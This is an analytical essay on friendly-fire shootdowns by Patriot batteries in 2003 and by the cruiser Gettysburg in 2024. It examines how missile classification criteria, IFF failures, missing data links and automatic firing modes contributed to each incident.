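The Board thought the criteria "should have been much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". To see what tightening could achieve, suppose that a system scores every track from 0 to 10 for speed and for steepness of descent. The numbers here are invented, and how Patriot combines its criteria is not public. Missile A flies fast and shallow, scoring 8 to 9 for speed and 2 to 3 for steepness. Missile B flies slow and steep, scoring 4 to 5 for speed and 7 to 8 for steepness. To catch both with one range for each feature, a programmer has to accept any speed from 4 to 9 and any steepness from 2 to 8. An aircraft scoring 5 for speed and 3 for steepness would then count as a missile, although it resembles neither A nor B.

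If the enemy has only missile A, the programmer can narrow the ranges to fit it, and the aircraft will no longer match. But the system will then miss missile B if the enemy has secretly bought some. The programmer could instead store A and B as two separate profiles, which would catch both missiles and still reject the aircraft. That works less well as more missiles are added, because the profiles together cover more of the ways an aircraft can fly.

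Broad criteria therefore protect a battery against weapons that intelligence officers have overlooked, and they work without adjustment wherever the Army sends it, which matters because the Army deploys Patriot around the world. Narrow criteria depend on a correct list of the enemy's weapons, and someone has to turn that list into limits, load them into every battery's computer, and replace them when the battery moves or the threat changes. The Cove recommends matching the criteria as closely as possible to the known threat. According to its article, doing this for Australia's new air defense system will take constant refinement and help from the country's entire intelligence enterprise.

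In 2003 nobody had adapted the criteria in the battery's computer to Iraq. McCarthy explains that battalion headquarters would normally send details of the local threat over its data link, which this battery lacked. He says headquarters could still have read out the instructions over the voice relay through a neighboring battery, and the crew could have typed narrower criteria into the system's tables. He cites no source for this, but it is plausible because the Army's 1987 manual already described crews or their headquarters entering the criteria for identifying aircraft. If he is right, the software allowed tighter criteria, and the failure was organizational.

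It is unclear what the "known threat" consisted of. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, writes that nobody expected an anti-radiation missile threat in the region. If so, narrowing the anti-radiation missile class would have added little expected risk, and commanders could have required extra evidence for any track in it. But broad criteria exist to catch unexpected weapons, and a radar crew that fails to recognize one may be killed before it can correct the settings.

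The published findings do not show that criteria fitted to Iraq would have excluded ZG710. Testing this would require running its recorded track through the classifier again with the narrower limits, along with the tracks of other aircraft landing in Kuwait and simulated missiles. The summary contains no results from such a replay. The Board's phrase "much tauter" gives a reasonable direction for moving the threshold, but no specific limits.

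### A class that carried its own permission to fire

After the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement could still have prevented the crew from firing. But they allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defense, so the classification alone justified firing. On the *Vincennes*, Captain Rogers at least had to judge whether an aircraft showed hostile intent. The Patriot crew had no such judgment to make once they believed the symbol, because a missile flying at a radar is clearly hostile.

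The Board found the rules "not robust enough" to prevent a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile and then engaged. Rules of engagement cannot change how the software classifies an aircraft, but they can require a further check before a launch, such as confirmation from another sensor or from headquarters. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament more precisely that the rules failed to protect a friendly aircraft "without a functioning IFF system". The crew most needed a second test in that situation, but the rules did not require one.

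A stricter weapons control status would not have helped much either. The Cove reports that the battery was operating under "weapons tight", which permits fire only on tracks identified as hostile. Once the software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, the aircraft counted as hostile and the battery was permitted to fire. Shortly after the shootdowns, a critic in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* argued that a system unable to tell missiles from airplanes needs much more restrictive rules. The Board's findings support him on this point, because a rule that relies on the software's classification repeats any error in it.

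### What a delay could have changed

The Board also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. A track's classification is provisional, because the software can check the track against its criteria again as the radar adds new positions. A landing aircraft will eventually level off or turn toward its runway, and its path then no longer resembles that of a missile homing on a radar, which has to keep closing on its target.

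Time is therefore part of the threshold. A battery could require a track to fit the missile class for a set number of seconds before the crew may fire. Every missile on the worldwide list would still qualify, so the battery would keep its protection against unexpected types, but the crew would have less time to react. The crew had about a minute, so they could have waited for some of it. But setting such a rule requires knowing how soon the system would have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile, and how late the battery could have fired and still stopped a real one. The public accounts give neither figure.

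Army doctrine instead pushed crews to engage early. Shukla thinks a deliberate pause could have led to a correct classification, or given the crew time to check the track by other means. The Board says "probably" where Shukla says "could", which is safer while the timing remains unpublished.

Shukla compares the Tornado case with one involving the cruiser *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship like the *Vincennes*. On 21 December 2024, after its carrier group had spent hours defending itself against Houthi missiles and drones, the *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. As in the Tornado case, the ship fired in self-defense at an aircraft coming in to land. The jet was at about 2,000 feet and 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach control. Both crew members ejected safely. About 40 seconds later the ship fired at a second jet five miles behind,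 whose pilot evaded the missile. The *Gettysburg* had known faults in its identification and data-link equipment, so the incident is weak evidence about classification criteria, but it does show that a landing approach can look threatening to a crew that has been under attack.

### The Board's eight factors

The Board gave the immediate cause as the Patriot missile itself and listed eight contributory factors. It did not rank them.

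| Contributory factor | What the Board found | Bearing on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Much too broad for the known Iraqi threat | They are the threshold |
| Rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles | Too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | They set no second threshold before launch |
| Firing doctrine and crew training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | They limit how long evidence can build up |
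| Detached operation | The battery lacked the wider air picture | It reduced the evidence available to the crew |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded | They removed a possible friendly reply |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault unknown to the aircrew | It removed the reply that would have ruled out the class |
| Routing and airspace control | The procedures did not allow for the batteries' positions | They brought friendly aircraft to where they could fit the criteria |
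| Orders and instructions | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | None directly |

The first three factors determine how much evidence a launch required. An air force can address most of the others without changing Patriot's settings, which helps explain why different authorities drew different lessons from the shootdown.

### What the American investigators found

US Central Command released its conclusions on the same day as the British summary. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said the aircraft was misidentified because its transponder failed. The investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

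The British Board agreed that the transponder had failed and that the crew had complied with the rules, but it also listed the rules and the classification criteria as contributory factors. Central Command's published explanation cited only the transponder. Both explanations can be true, since a working transponder would have saved the aircraft and tighter criteria might have, but they lead to different remedies. Blaming the transponder alone means accepting a classifier that is safe only while every friendly aircraft has a working transponder, and some will fail in a large air campaign.

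Army investigators were more critical than the press release suggests. Hawley, who read documents from the boards of inquiry in 2004, reports that several operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic was liable to misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach operators' training or procedures. Units continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado was therefore a known type of error. Hawley does not give the error rates from those tests, which would be the natural starting point for deciding whether the criteria were acceptable.

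### Who was responsible for the criteria?

McCarthy set out to explain why each organization had allowed the error. He used CAST, an accident analysis method developed by his thesis supervisor, Nancy Leveson. It is based on her theory that safety depends on each level of an organization imposing constraints on the level below and getting feedback from it. In this theory, every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of what it controls, and accidents happen most often when that model is wrong.

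A CAST analyst first names the hazards in an accident and the constraints that should have controlled them. McCarthy identified three hazards. A friendly aircraft flew within range of the battery, nobody identified it as friendly, and the battery engaged it. He accepted that the first could not be removed, because friendly aircraft and air defenses must share airspace. His constraints included identifying friendly aircraft correctly, preventing launches at them and being able to stop a launch already in progress. The analyst then draws the chain of command, examines the physical events and works upward to find why each level failed to control the one below.

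McCarthy found that the battery's crew believed they were facing a missile and relied on Mode 4 to identify their own side. He traced the failure over the criteria through three levels. The battery used the criteria as supplied, its battalion headquarters sent no instruction to restrict them, and the combined headquarters in Qatar had no policy strict enough to prevent misclassification. In its published finding, the Board stated that the criteria should have been tighter, but not who should have tightened them. All three levels could have done so, but none had a clear duty to, so the criteria were likely to stay at their factory setting.

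McCarthy relied on the British summary and a Defense Science Board report for evidence about the case, so he often had to guess at people's reasons. For example, he suggests that the battalion may have believed detached operation would not hinder identification. His main recommendation on the criteria, that they should match the threats expected in the theater, was already the Board's view. He adds that they should be "neither too broad nor too narrow", but gives no figure for either limit.

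The lack of a number partly reflects Leveson's method. She criticizes risk calculations that treat the events leading to an accident as independent, and the Tornado case supports her criticism. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its absence narrowed the crew's view of the airspace and probably made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. Multiplying the probabilities of these two failures as if they were unrelated would have underestimated the risk. Still, whoever chooses the criteria needs to know how often they misclassify aircraft, and a diagram of the chain of command does not provide that figure.

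### Automatic or semi-automatic?

The public sources do not establish which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and the Board considered what would have happened if they had delayed firing. Central Command also concluded that the crew had fired. These accounts fit semi-automatic mode, in which the battery does not fire until a person authorizes it.

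The evidence that the battery was in automatic mode is weaker. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) notes that the shootdowns were "believed to be" in automatic mode. He presented the slides the day before the British findings came out. Hawley recalls that after the Tornado incident, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. This implies that units in the theater were using automatic mode, but not that this battery fired in it. The British description of the battery as "autonomous" refers to its missing data link, not its firing mode.

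It is therefore more likely that the crew authorized the launch, but this does not show that a person independently checked the classification. The crew could see the symbol and the failed IFF query, but the software had already counted the missing reply toward classifying the aircraft as a missile.

### What changed afterward

None of the public accounts reports a change to the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The Board made twelve recommendations, and the Ministry of Defence published five of them. Those five covered research on the Tornado's IFF, closer coordination over airspace and the circulation of the findings. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added three more, on IFF checks after takeoff, cockpit warnings and liaison. The criteria belonged to the US Army, so the Board asked that its full report go to the American investigators and that British liaison officers follow up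 on what the Americans did.

The clearest change on the American side was to the rules for firing. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in April, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense, according to Hawley. This added the second test that had been missing in the Tornado case, without changing the classifier. It also made batteries more likely to fail to engage a real missile, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for them to ask permission. Hawley thought the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

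The Army also developed a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. Hawley describes its fixes as wide-ranging but does not list tighter missile criteria among them. In an operational test of the package, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that the unclassified material on the planned corrections was "pretty vague". The Army may have narrowed the criteria in secret, but outsiders cannot verify this or measure what the narrower settings would miss.

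## What a missing identification reply and a broken data link tell the classifier

The Tornado's missing IFF reply counted toward labelling it a missile, but a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder wouldn't have replied either. The crew had few other ways to tell the two apart because the battery had no data link to the rest of the air defense network.

### What a reply proves and what silence leaves open

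Mode 4 is an encrypted form of IFF, so a transponder can answer correctly only if it has the current key. An enemy is unlikely to have that key, so a valid answer is close to proof that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because equipment can fail and airliners don't carry Mode 4. In *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, DOT&E says Mode 4's successor is meant to identify friendly platforms, and expects commanders to combine it with other techniques to identify enemies and neutrals.

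Even a valid reply is reliable only if its encryption keeps an enemy from faking it and it comes from the aircraft in question. Early in the development of Mode 5, DOT&E reported a delay in certifying its cryptographic computers because the basic reply was considered vulnerable to spoofing. The Mode 2 reply received by the *Vincennes* apparently did not come from the aircraft it was attributed to.

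A friendly aircraft appears as a friend only if several steps all work. The interrogator, which sends the query, must have the right codes, and its beam must reach the aircraft. The transponder must have power, be switched on and hold matching codes. Replies from two aircraft flying close together can overlap. Once a reply arrives, software must attach it to the right track and put it on the right screen. An operator usually cannot tell which step has failed, because most of these faults look the same on the display.

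Repeating the query helps with some of these failures. If the beam missed the aircraft or two replies overlapped, another query a few seconds later may well succeed. But if the transponder has no power, every later query will fail too. Counting each failed query as new evidence against the aircraft would therefore be a mistake. How much even one failure should count depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying and how often their IFF breaks down.

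### Why the Tornado did not answer

The RAF's Board of Inquiry found no firm evidence that Tornado ZG710 had answered any IFF query during its mission, according to the Ministry of Defence. Nobody had noticed a problem. The ground crew tested the IFF before engine start and found it working, and a British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times during the flight.

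None of these checks could show that the system was working over Kuwait. The ground crew had tested only Mode 4, as the procedures required, and a test before engine start cannot reveal a fault that develops later. The Rapier unit's log contained no complaint about ZG710, but the Board did not say that the unit had received a reply from it. The switch positions showed the navigator how he had set the system, but not whether it was transmitting.

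The Board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, deliberately or by accident. It thought a power supply failure was most likely, because investigators had learned that the cockpit might not display certain IFF-related power failures. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

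The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. A Mode 1 reply might have got through if only ZG710's Mode 4 equipment had failed, but not if the whole transponder had lost power. The Board's published findings do not settle which happened, so it is not certain that the missing codes were a cause of this loss, although they were a danger to any aircraft with a Mode 4 fault.

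The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended two changes. Every aircraft should complete a challenge-and-response check with a control authority after takeoff, to test the IFF in flight. The RAF should also modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure set off the cockpit warning. The check would catch a fault present at the start of a mission, and the warning would catch one that appeared over Iraq. The RAF was making both changes when the Ministry published its summary in May 2004.

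These fixes are good and cost little compared with redesigning an air defense system, but they only alert the aircrew to the fault. The crew can then follow the procedures for a failed IFF if the instructions are clear, which they were not in 2003. The fixes do not change how a Patriot battery interprets a missing IFF reply. Someone still has to tell the battery that a friendly aircraft is returning without IFF, and the battery that shot down ZG710 was hard to contact.

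### What the missing link could have supplied

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The Board thought a better view of the wider operation would have made the crew more likely to identify ZG710 as a friend, even without a working IFF.

The Board did not explain how a working data link could have helped, but there are at least two ways. Another unit might already have identified the aircraft, for example because a controller had spoken to the pilot, and the battalion's computer could then have sent that identity to the battery with the track. The link could also have shown where the aircraft had been. An anti-radiation missile flies for minutes at most, whereas ZG710 had flown back from Iraq. If another radar had tracked it for a quarter of an hour at an aircraft's speed, its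 final descent should not have made anyone think it was a missile. A battery that depends on its own radar may see only the last part of a flight, which in this case was the part that fit the missile class.

The track's history would have been enough to justify holding fire, even if nobody knew whose aircraft it was. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that Patriot had no assigned air defense role in the war, so in principle a battery had no reason to fire at anything it recognized as an aircraft. A long track could have ruled out a missile just as a Mode 4 reply would have.

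However, a working link would have been only as useful as the information it carried. The Board's task force found that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share a common picture of the air. It thought the military was "a long way" from having these systems routinely exchange data and match up their tracks, though people tended to assume they already did. The military lacked the communication links, the overall design and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors.

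Correlating tracks is hard because two radars never measure exactly the same position, so a computer has to decide whether two nearby tracks are one aircraft or two. If it wrongly keeps them apart, a friendly aircraft can appear twice, once as a friend and once as an unknown, and if it wrongly merges them, an enemy can be labeled a friend. In one briefing to the task force, Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses spoke partly about limits that Pentagon regulations placed on track correlation, which suggests that some of the obstacles were administrative.

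The task force wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. ZG710's battery was therefore an extreme case of a common problem, and delivering its missing equipment on time would have solved only part of the problem.

### A known weakness in Mode 4

The task force also concluded that Mode 4 as a whole "performed very poorly" in the war. The same thing had happened in many training exercises, so the task force was not surprised, but it remained puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The full report is classified, and the summary published by the Defense Science Board gives no failure rate.

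This finding makes it hard to treat the failure of the Tornado's transponder as a rare fault, though US Central Command's explanation could be read that way. If Mode 4 often failed in exercises, the Army had reason before the war to expect that some friendly aircraft would not reply. It could have told crews to give a missing reply less weight, or required other evidence before they fired on an aircraft that had not replied.

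The task force wanted Mode 4 repaired and additional protection such as safe return corridors for aircraft. An aircraft can follow a corridor even if its transponder has no power. But a published return procedure had not protected the Tornado ZG710, and a corridor works only if every battery's crew knows where it runs and the software or the crew treats a track inside it as probably friendly. A corridor could have helped the Tornado only if the crew also applied that test to tracks labelled as missiles.

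### Mode 5 and its tests

The American armed services and some NATO countries have since developed Mode 5, which uses a new signal and stronger encryption. DOT&E lists two features that address innocent causes of a missing reply. Each transponder waits a random interval before replying, so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. A "lethal interrogation", which a shooter sends just before firing, can also draw a reply from a Mode 5 transponder left on standby.

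The lethal interrogation would not have saved ZG710 if the Board was right about the power failure, because it can override a switch setting but cannot make an unpowered transponder transmit. It would be more useful against a simpler mistake, such as a pilot setting the transponder to standby over enemy territory and forgetting to turn it back on.

Each service developed its own Mode 5 equipment, which worried DOT&E's testers from the start. In *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, DOT&E found no coherent strategy for buying or testing the equipment and a significant risk that some of it would not work together and would fail to prevent fratricide. After the Navy's operational assessment of July 2009, DOT&E reported false targets, "track swapping" and reliability below the required threshold. False targets and swapped tracks are in one respect more dangerous than a missing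 reply, because they can give a friend's identity to the wrong object. DOT&E recorded that Navy components later met their performance thresholds and that the service approved full-rate production in July 2012, but nobody had yet established how well the components worked with other systems.

The services tested Mode 5 identification equipment off the US East Coast in June 2013. American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties over two weeks, with transponders and interrogators from several manufacturers. Most of the systems DOT&E named worked together, including those on F-15 and F-16 fighters and the Army's Sentinel radar. The testers found deficiencies in Patriot and Aegis, which both needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation, and put the details in a classified assessment. Aegis could not join the test at the start because the published instructions for starting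 its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The Navy later corrected the manuals.

The same test showed that some command systems could receive a Mode 5 identity but could not pass it directly over Link 16, American forces' main tactical data link, because the services had adopted different versions of the message standard. A radar plane could therefore have identified an aircraft as friendly without being able to tell a Patriot battery. DOT&E wanted Patriot and Aegis to return for another joint test, planned for fiscal year 2017 or 2018, before the services declared Mode 5 fully operational in 2020. The 2013 results are weak evidence of how Patriot and Aegis perform now, but they show that a better transponder is not enough if the shooter cannot use the reply.

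### From MEADS to IBCS

In 2005 the United States planned to fix Patriot's isolation with the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which it was developing with European partners. A MEADS battery would have had three radars covering all directions and close connections to other air defense systems. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to finish migrating to MEADS around 2015 but thought the transition would be difficult.

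The US Army never made that transition and turned instead to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that connects different radars and launchers so that crews can use their combined data. For a case like the Tornado, the main benefit would be a longer history of each track. Tracking an aircraft from several directions would also make a descent toward one radar less likely to look like an attack.

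IBCS still has to solve the correlation problem, and it can distribute wrong labels as efficiently as right ones. It also makes each battery more dependent on its connection. A better network would have been little help to the battery in Kuwait until its communications equipment arrived. Whoever sets the firing threshold therefore has to decide what a disconnected battery may do. Forbidding it to fire on any track that another unit has not confirmed would be safest for friendly aircraft, but would leave the battery exposed to a real anti-radiation missile when no other unit could help.

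### The *Gettysburg* in December 2024

When the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea, it had more sources of information than the Patriot battery in Kuwait. The ship was in charge of air defense for its carrier group. Its crew mistook the jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation.

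The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways. Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies did not match tracks from the network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. The trouble was on the ship receiving the replies, whereas in 2003 the main fault was in the aircraft. A senior officer told TWZ that the Navy later found the IFF software problem "across the board", not only on cruisers.

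Link 16 was also unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down that evening from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the ship fired. Link 16 should have offered a second way to recognize the jets. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary, explains that aircraft on the link automatically send the fleet messages with their precise location and identity. The investigators listed a problem with these messages among the ship's deficiencies. The IFF and the data link can back each other up only if they don't fail together, and on the *Gettysburg* both were in poor condition at the same time.

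Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

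The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over while the jets were on their way back, and that nobody had told the incoming operators the IFF was faulty. The returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Investigators quoted by Air Force Times said the crew acted on an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The missing identity would have been some evidence against the jets if the equipment had been working, but it was almost no evidence given the faults, and the operators had no reason to discount it.

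Track data shared across a carrier group can correct a mistaken identification only if someone has the duty and the time to act on it. At 11:25 p.m., the minute in which the firing began, the group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where there had supposedly been a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. Besides the two jets it fired at, the ship had targeted a third.

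The investigators still held the ship's captain responsible, because they judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF or the data link. Their faults made a false identification much more likely, though better-informed operators could still have prevented the shot.

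### Counting silence only when the query works

The *Gettysburg* case suggests that a missing reply should count against a track only to the extent that the shooter has reason to think its own IFF is working. Neither the broad missile criteria of 2003 nor a better transponder would provide this rule. A battery without Mode 1 codes, for instance, learns nothing about a track's Mode 1 transponder, because it cannot send a usable query. Its software should record "not asked" instead of "no reply" and leave the score unchanged.

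A ship's crew can sometimes detect faults in their own receiving equipment by querying an aircraft they already know is friendly, such as their own helicopter. If it does not answer, or if several friendly aircraft fall silent at about the same time, the crew should suspect their equipment before the aircraft. Intermittent faults make this check less reliable, because a query can succeed one minute and fail the next. The check would not have helped ZG710, whose fault was in the aircraft, so a battery also needs an estimate of how often friendly transponders fail when its own interrogator is working.

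Suppose a ship requires two signs of a missile before it fires and counts a missing IFF reply as one of them. If the IFF fails and the software stops counting missing replies, the crew will need another sign, perhaps a second radar's track or a few more seconds of flight. When real cruise missiles are coming in, those seconds increase the chance that the crew won't engage one in time. The Navy has reduced the problem at its source, with more than $55 million of corrections to Aegis software since the shootdown, according to TWZ. But equipment will keep failing in combat, and unless someone has decided beforehand how the firing criteria should change when the IFF fails, the crew will have to work it out under attack.

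## The F/A-18 in April 2003: automatic mode and a missile that did not exist

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Unlike the battery that shot down the Tornado, the one that fired on White was in direct contact with its battalion headquarters, but headquarters had the same false missile on its own screens. According to Hawley, the officer whose order set off the launch had meant only to ready the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode.

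### Missiles that were not there

Patriot crews had been seeing false tracks since before the invasion. Riggs (2004) was a Dallas television reporter traveling with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait. *Blue On Blue* reports that the battalion's screens showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations center and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

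His station reported hundreds of these tracks before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), and soldiers had only malfunctioning cell phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real. An Army report quoted in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* said the problem occurred at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". The software usually corrected the mistakes on its own, so a false track did no harm as long as no battery fired before the correction.

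Theodore Postol, a missile defense critic at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that the batteries were picking up one another's radar signals. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return, so a pulse from a neighboring radar can look like an echo from an object at some arbitrary distance. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org added that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. Both men were outsiders, but the Army also concluded that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery that shot down White, according to *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008). Stearns was the federal judge who heard a lawsuit by White's family against Raytheon.

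The Army had some warning before the invasion. A Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the marines in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice on them. Patriots with simulated missiles had also "shot down" friendly aircraft, including a formation of four F-16s, in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, according to CBS News.

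### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the loss of the Tornado, a US Air Force F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when its pilot got a warning that a radar was targeting him. He took it for an Iraqi missile system and fired an anti-radiation missile. It destroyed a Patriot battery's radar dish but injured no one, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003). (CBS News dates the incident to 25 March.)

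The Post reported that the Patriot had apparently locked on to the F-16 and was preparing to fire. The lock alone is weak evidence that it was about to fire, because a Patriot radar tracks whatever it detects, including friendly aircraft. But the pilot, much like the Patriot crews, had little time to find out whether the one alarming signal he had came from a friend or an enemy.

The Register's *Patriot missile* reports Postol's statement that the only anti-radiation missile in the theater was the American HARM, the type the F-16 fired. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was an anti-radiation missile. If Postol was right, any real one would also have been American.

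The incident also shows that false engagements do harm beyond the aircraft they destroy. Pilots who expect their own side's batteries to shoot at them may shoot first, and a battery that loses its radar can't protect anyone. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as saying that many allied pilots thought Patriot was a greater danger than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns.

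### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, because they wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before it fired. The system could engage a track only after someone returned at least one launcher to ready.

The arrangement needed no new software, and units could adopt it in the middle of a war. It gave good protection while the launchers stayed on standby, since a false track that appeared and vanished could not cause a launch. That protection ended when an operator readied a launcher. In semi-automatic mode an operator authorizes fire at one particular track, but in automatic mode readying a launcher allows the system to fire at any track that qualifies. People would also tend to ready the launchers just when a threatening track had appeared, so the command that was supposed to begin a second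 look could launch a missile before that look was finished.

### The night of 2 April

US Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which also designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile. Its crew decided the missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending.

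Riggs had left by then, but his Army sources identified the second battery as Echo Battery of the battalion he had traveled with. They told him the symbol on its screens did not resemble any earlier false track. The system showed that several batteries were tracking the missile, and gave it a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. Intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

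The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the battalion's command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

White radioed his flight lead that he had seen the missiles, which followed him when he turned. According to CBS News, Navy officials told his father that the encounter lasted about four seconds. Echo's screens showed a ballistic missile as destroyed, and Riggs's sources described the crews as euphoric.

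About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery nearly shot down the lead aircraft as well. The aircraft's symbol had suddenly changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile, and the battery had orders to launch. But the battery was farther back, so its officers had time to look at the flight data, and they held their fire.

### A ghost or a misread aircraft?

The published accounts disagree about what the system was tracking. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Echo fired at a false track caused by interference. The PAC-3, the newer type of Patriot interceptor, destroys its target by flying into it, using its own seeker for the final approach. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and picked up the nearby F/A-18. Central Command instead said that crews detected the jet and mistook it for a missile, and Hawley himself had written in 2007 that the system misclassified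 the F/A-18.

The two possible causes require different fixes. If the track was White's aircraft, this was the same kind of error as with the Tornado, and tighter criteria for speed or trajectory might have prevented it. But interference could produce a track with a missile's speed and path, which would meet even very tight criteria. Detecting such a track requires some test of whether the object exists, such as a detection by a different type of sensor.

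Some evidence supports each version. Postol said that two of the interceptors fired at friendly planes made large course corrections to reach them, which suggests that the tracks and the planes were in different places. He thought the interceptors should have searched a smaller area. The size of that area is the last threshold before impact, and reducing it would make interceptors miss more real missiles whose tracks were slightly off. But the lead jet had appeared on the screens as an "unknown" before it became a "missile", which suggests that the system was tracking a real aircraft and changed its label. Postol's theory combines the two versions. He proposed that interference produced false targets, which the software then matched to real aircraft nearby. This fits most of the evidence, but nobody can check it against recordings from that night because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's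 data recorders were working.

Central Command found that matching reports at two batteries and the command center made the crews "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing one real missile. Agreement is strong evidence only when the observers make mistakes independently. If each of two radars has a one in a hundred chance of showing a false missile at a given moment, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both do is one in ten thousand. If the radars are disturbing each other, or misreading the same aircraft in the same way, the chance that both are wrong can stay close to one in a hundred, and the second report then adds almost no evidence.

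In an August 2003 letter that Raytheon cited in court, the commander of US naval forces in the region said an AWACS radar plane had been correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. The military had not connected Patriot to that independent source. The battalion's network linked Patriot radars only to each other, so the reports it passed on could all share one fault.

### Who gave the order to fire?

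NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary of Central Command's findings, which states that the command center ordered the battery "to launch status". Riggs had reported ten months earlier that an officer told Echo to bring its launchers up to operate, and that this "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. Both accounts of the order match Hawley's. The Washington Post's version of the findings differs: the center "ordered that two missiles be launched", which sounds like a deliberate decision.

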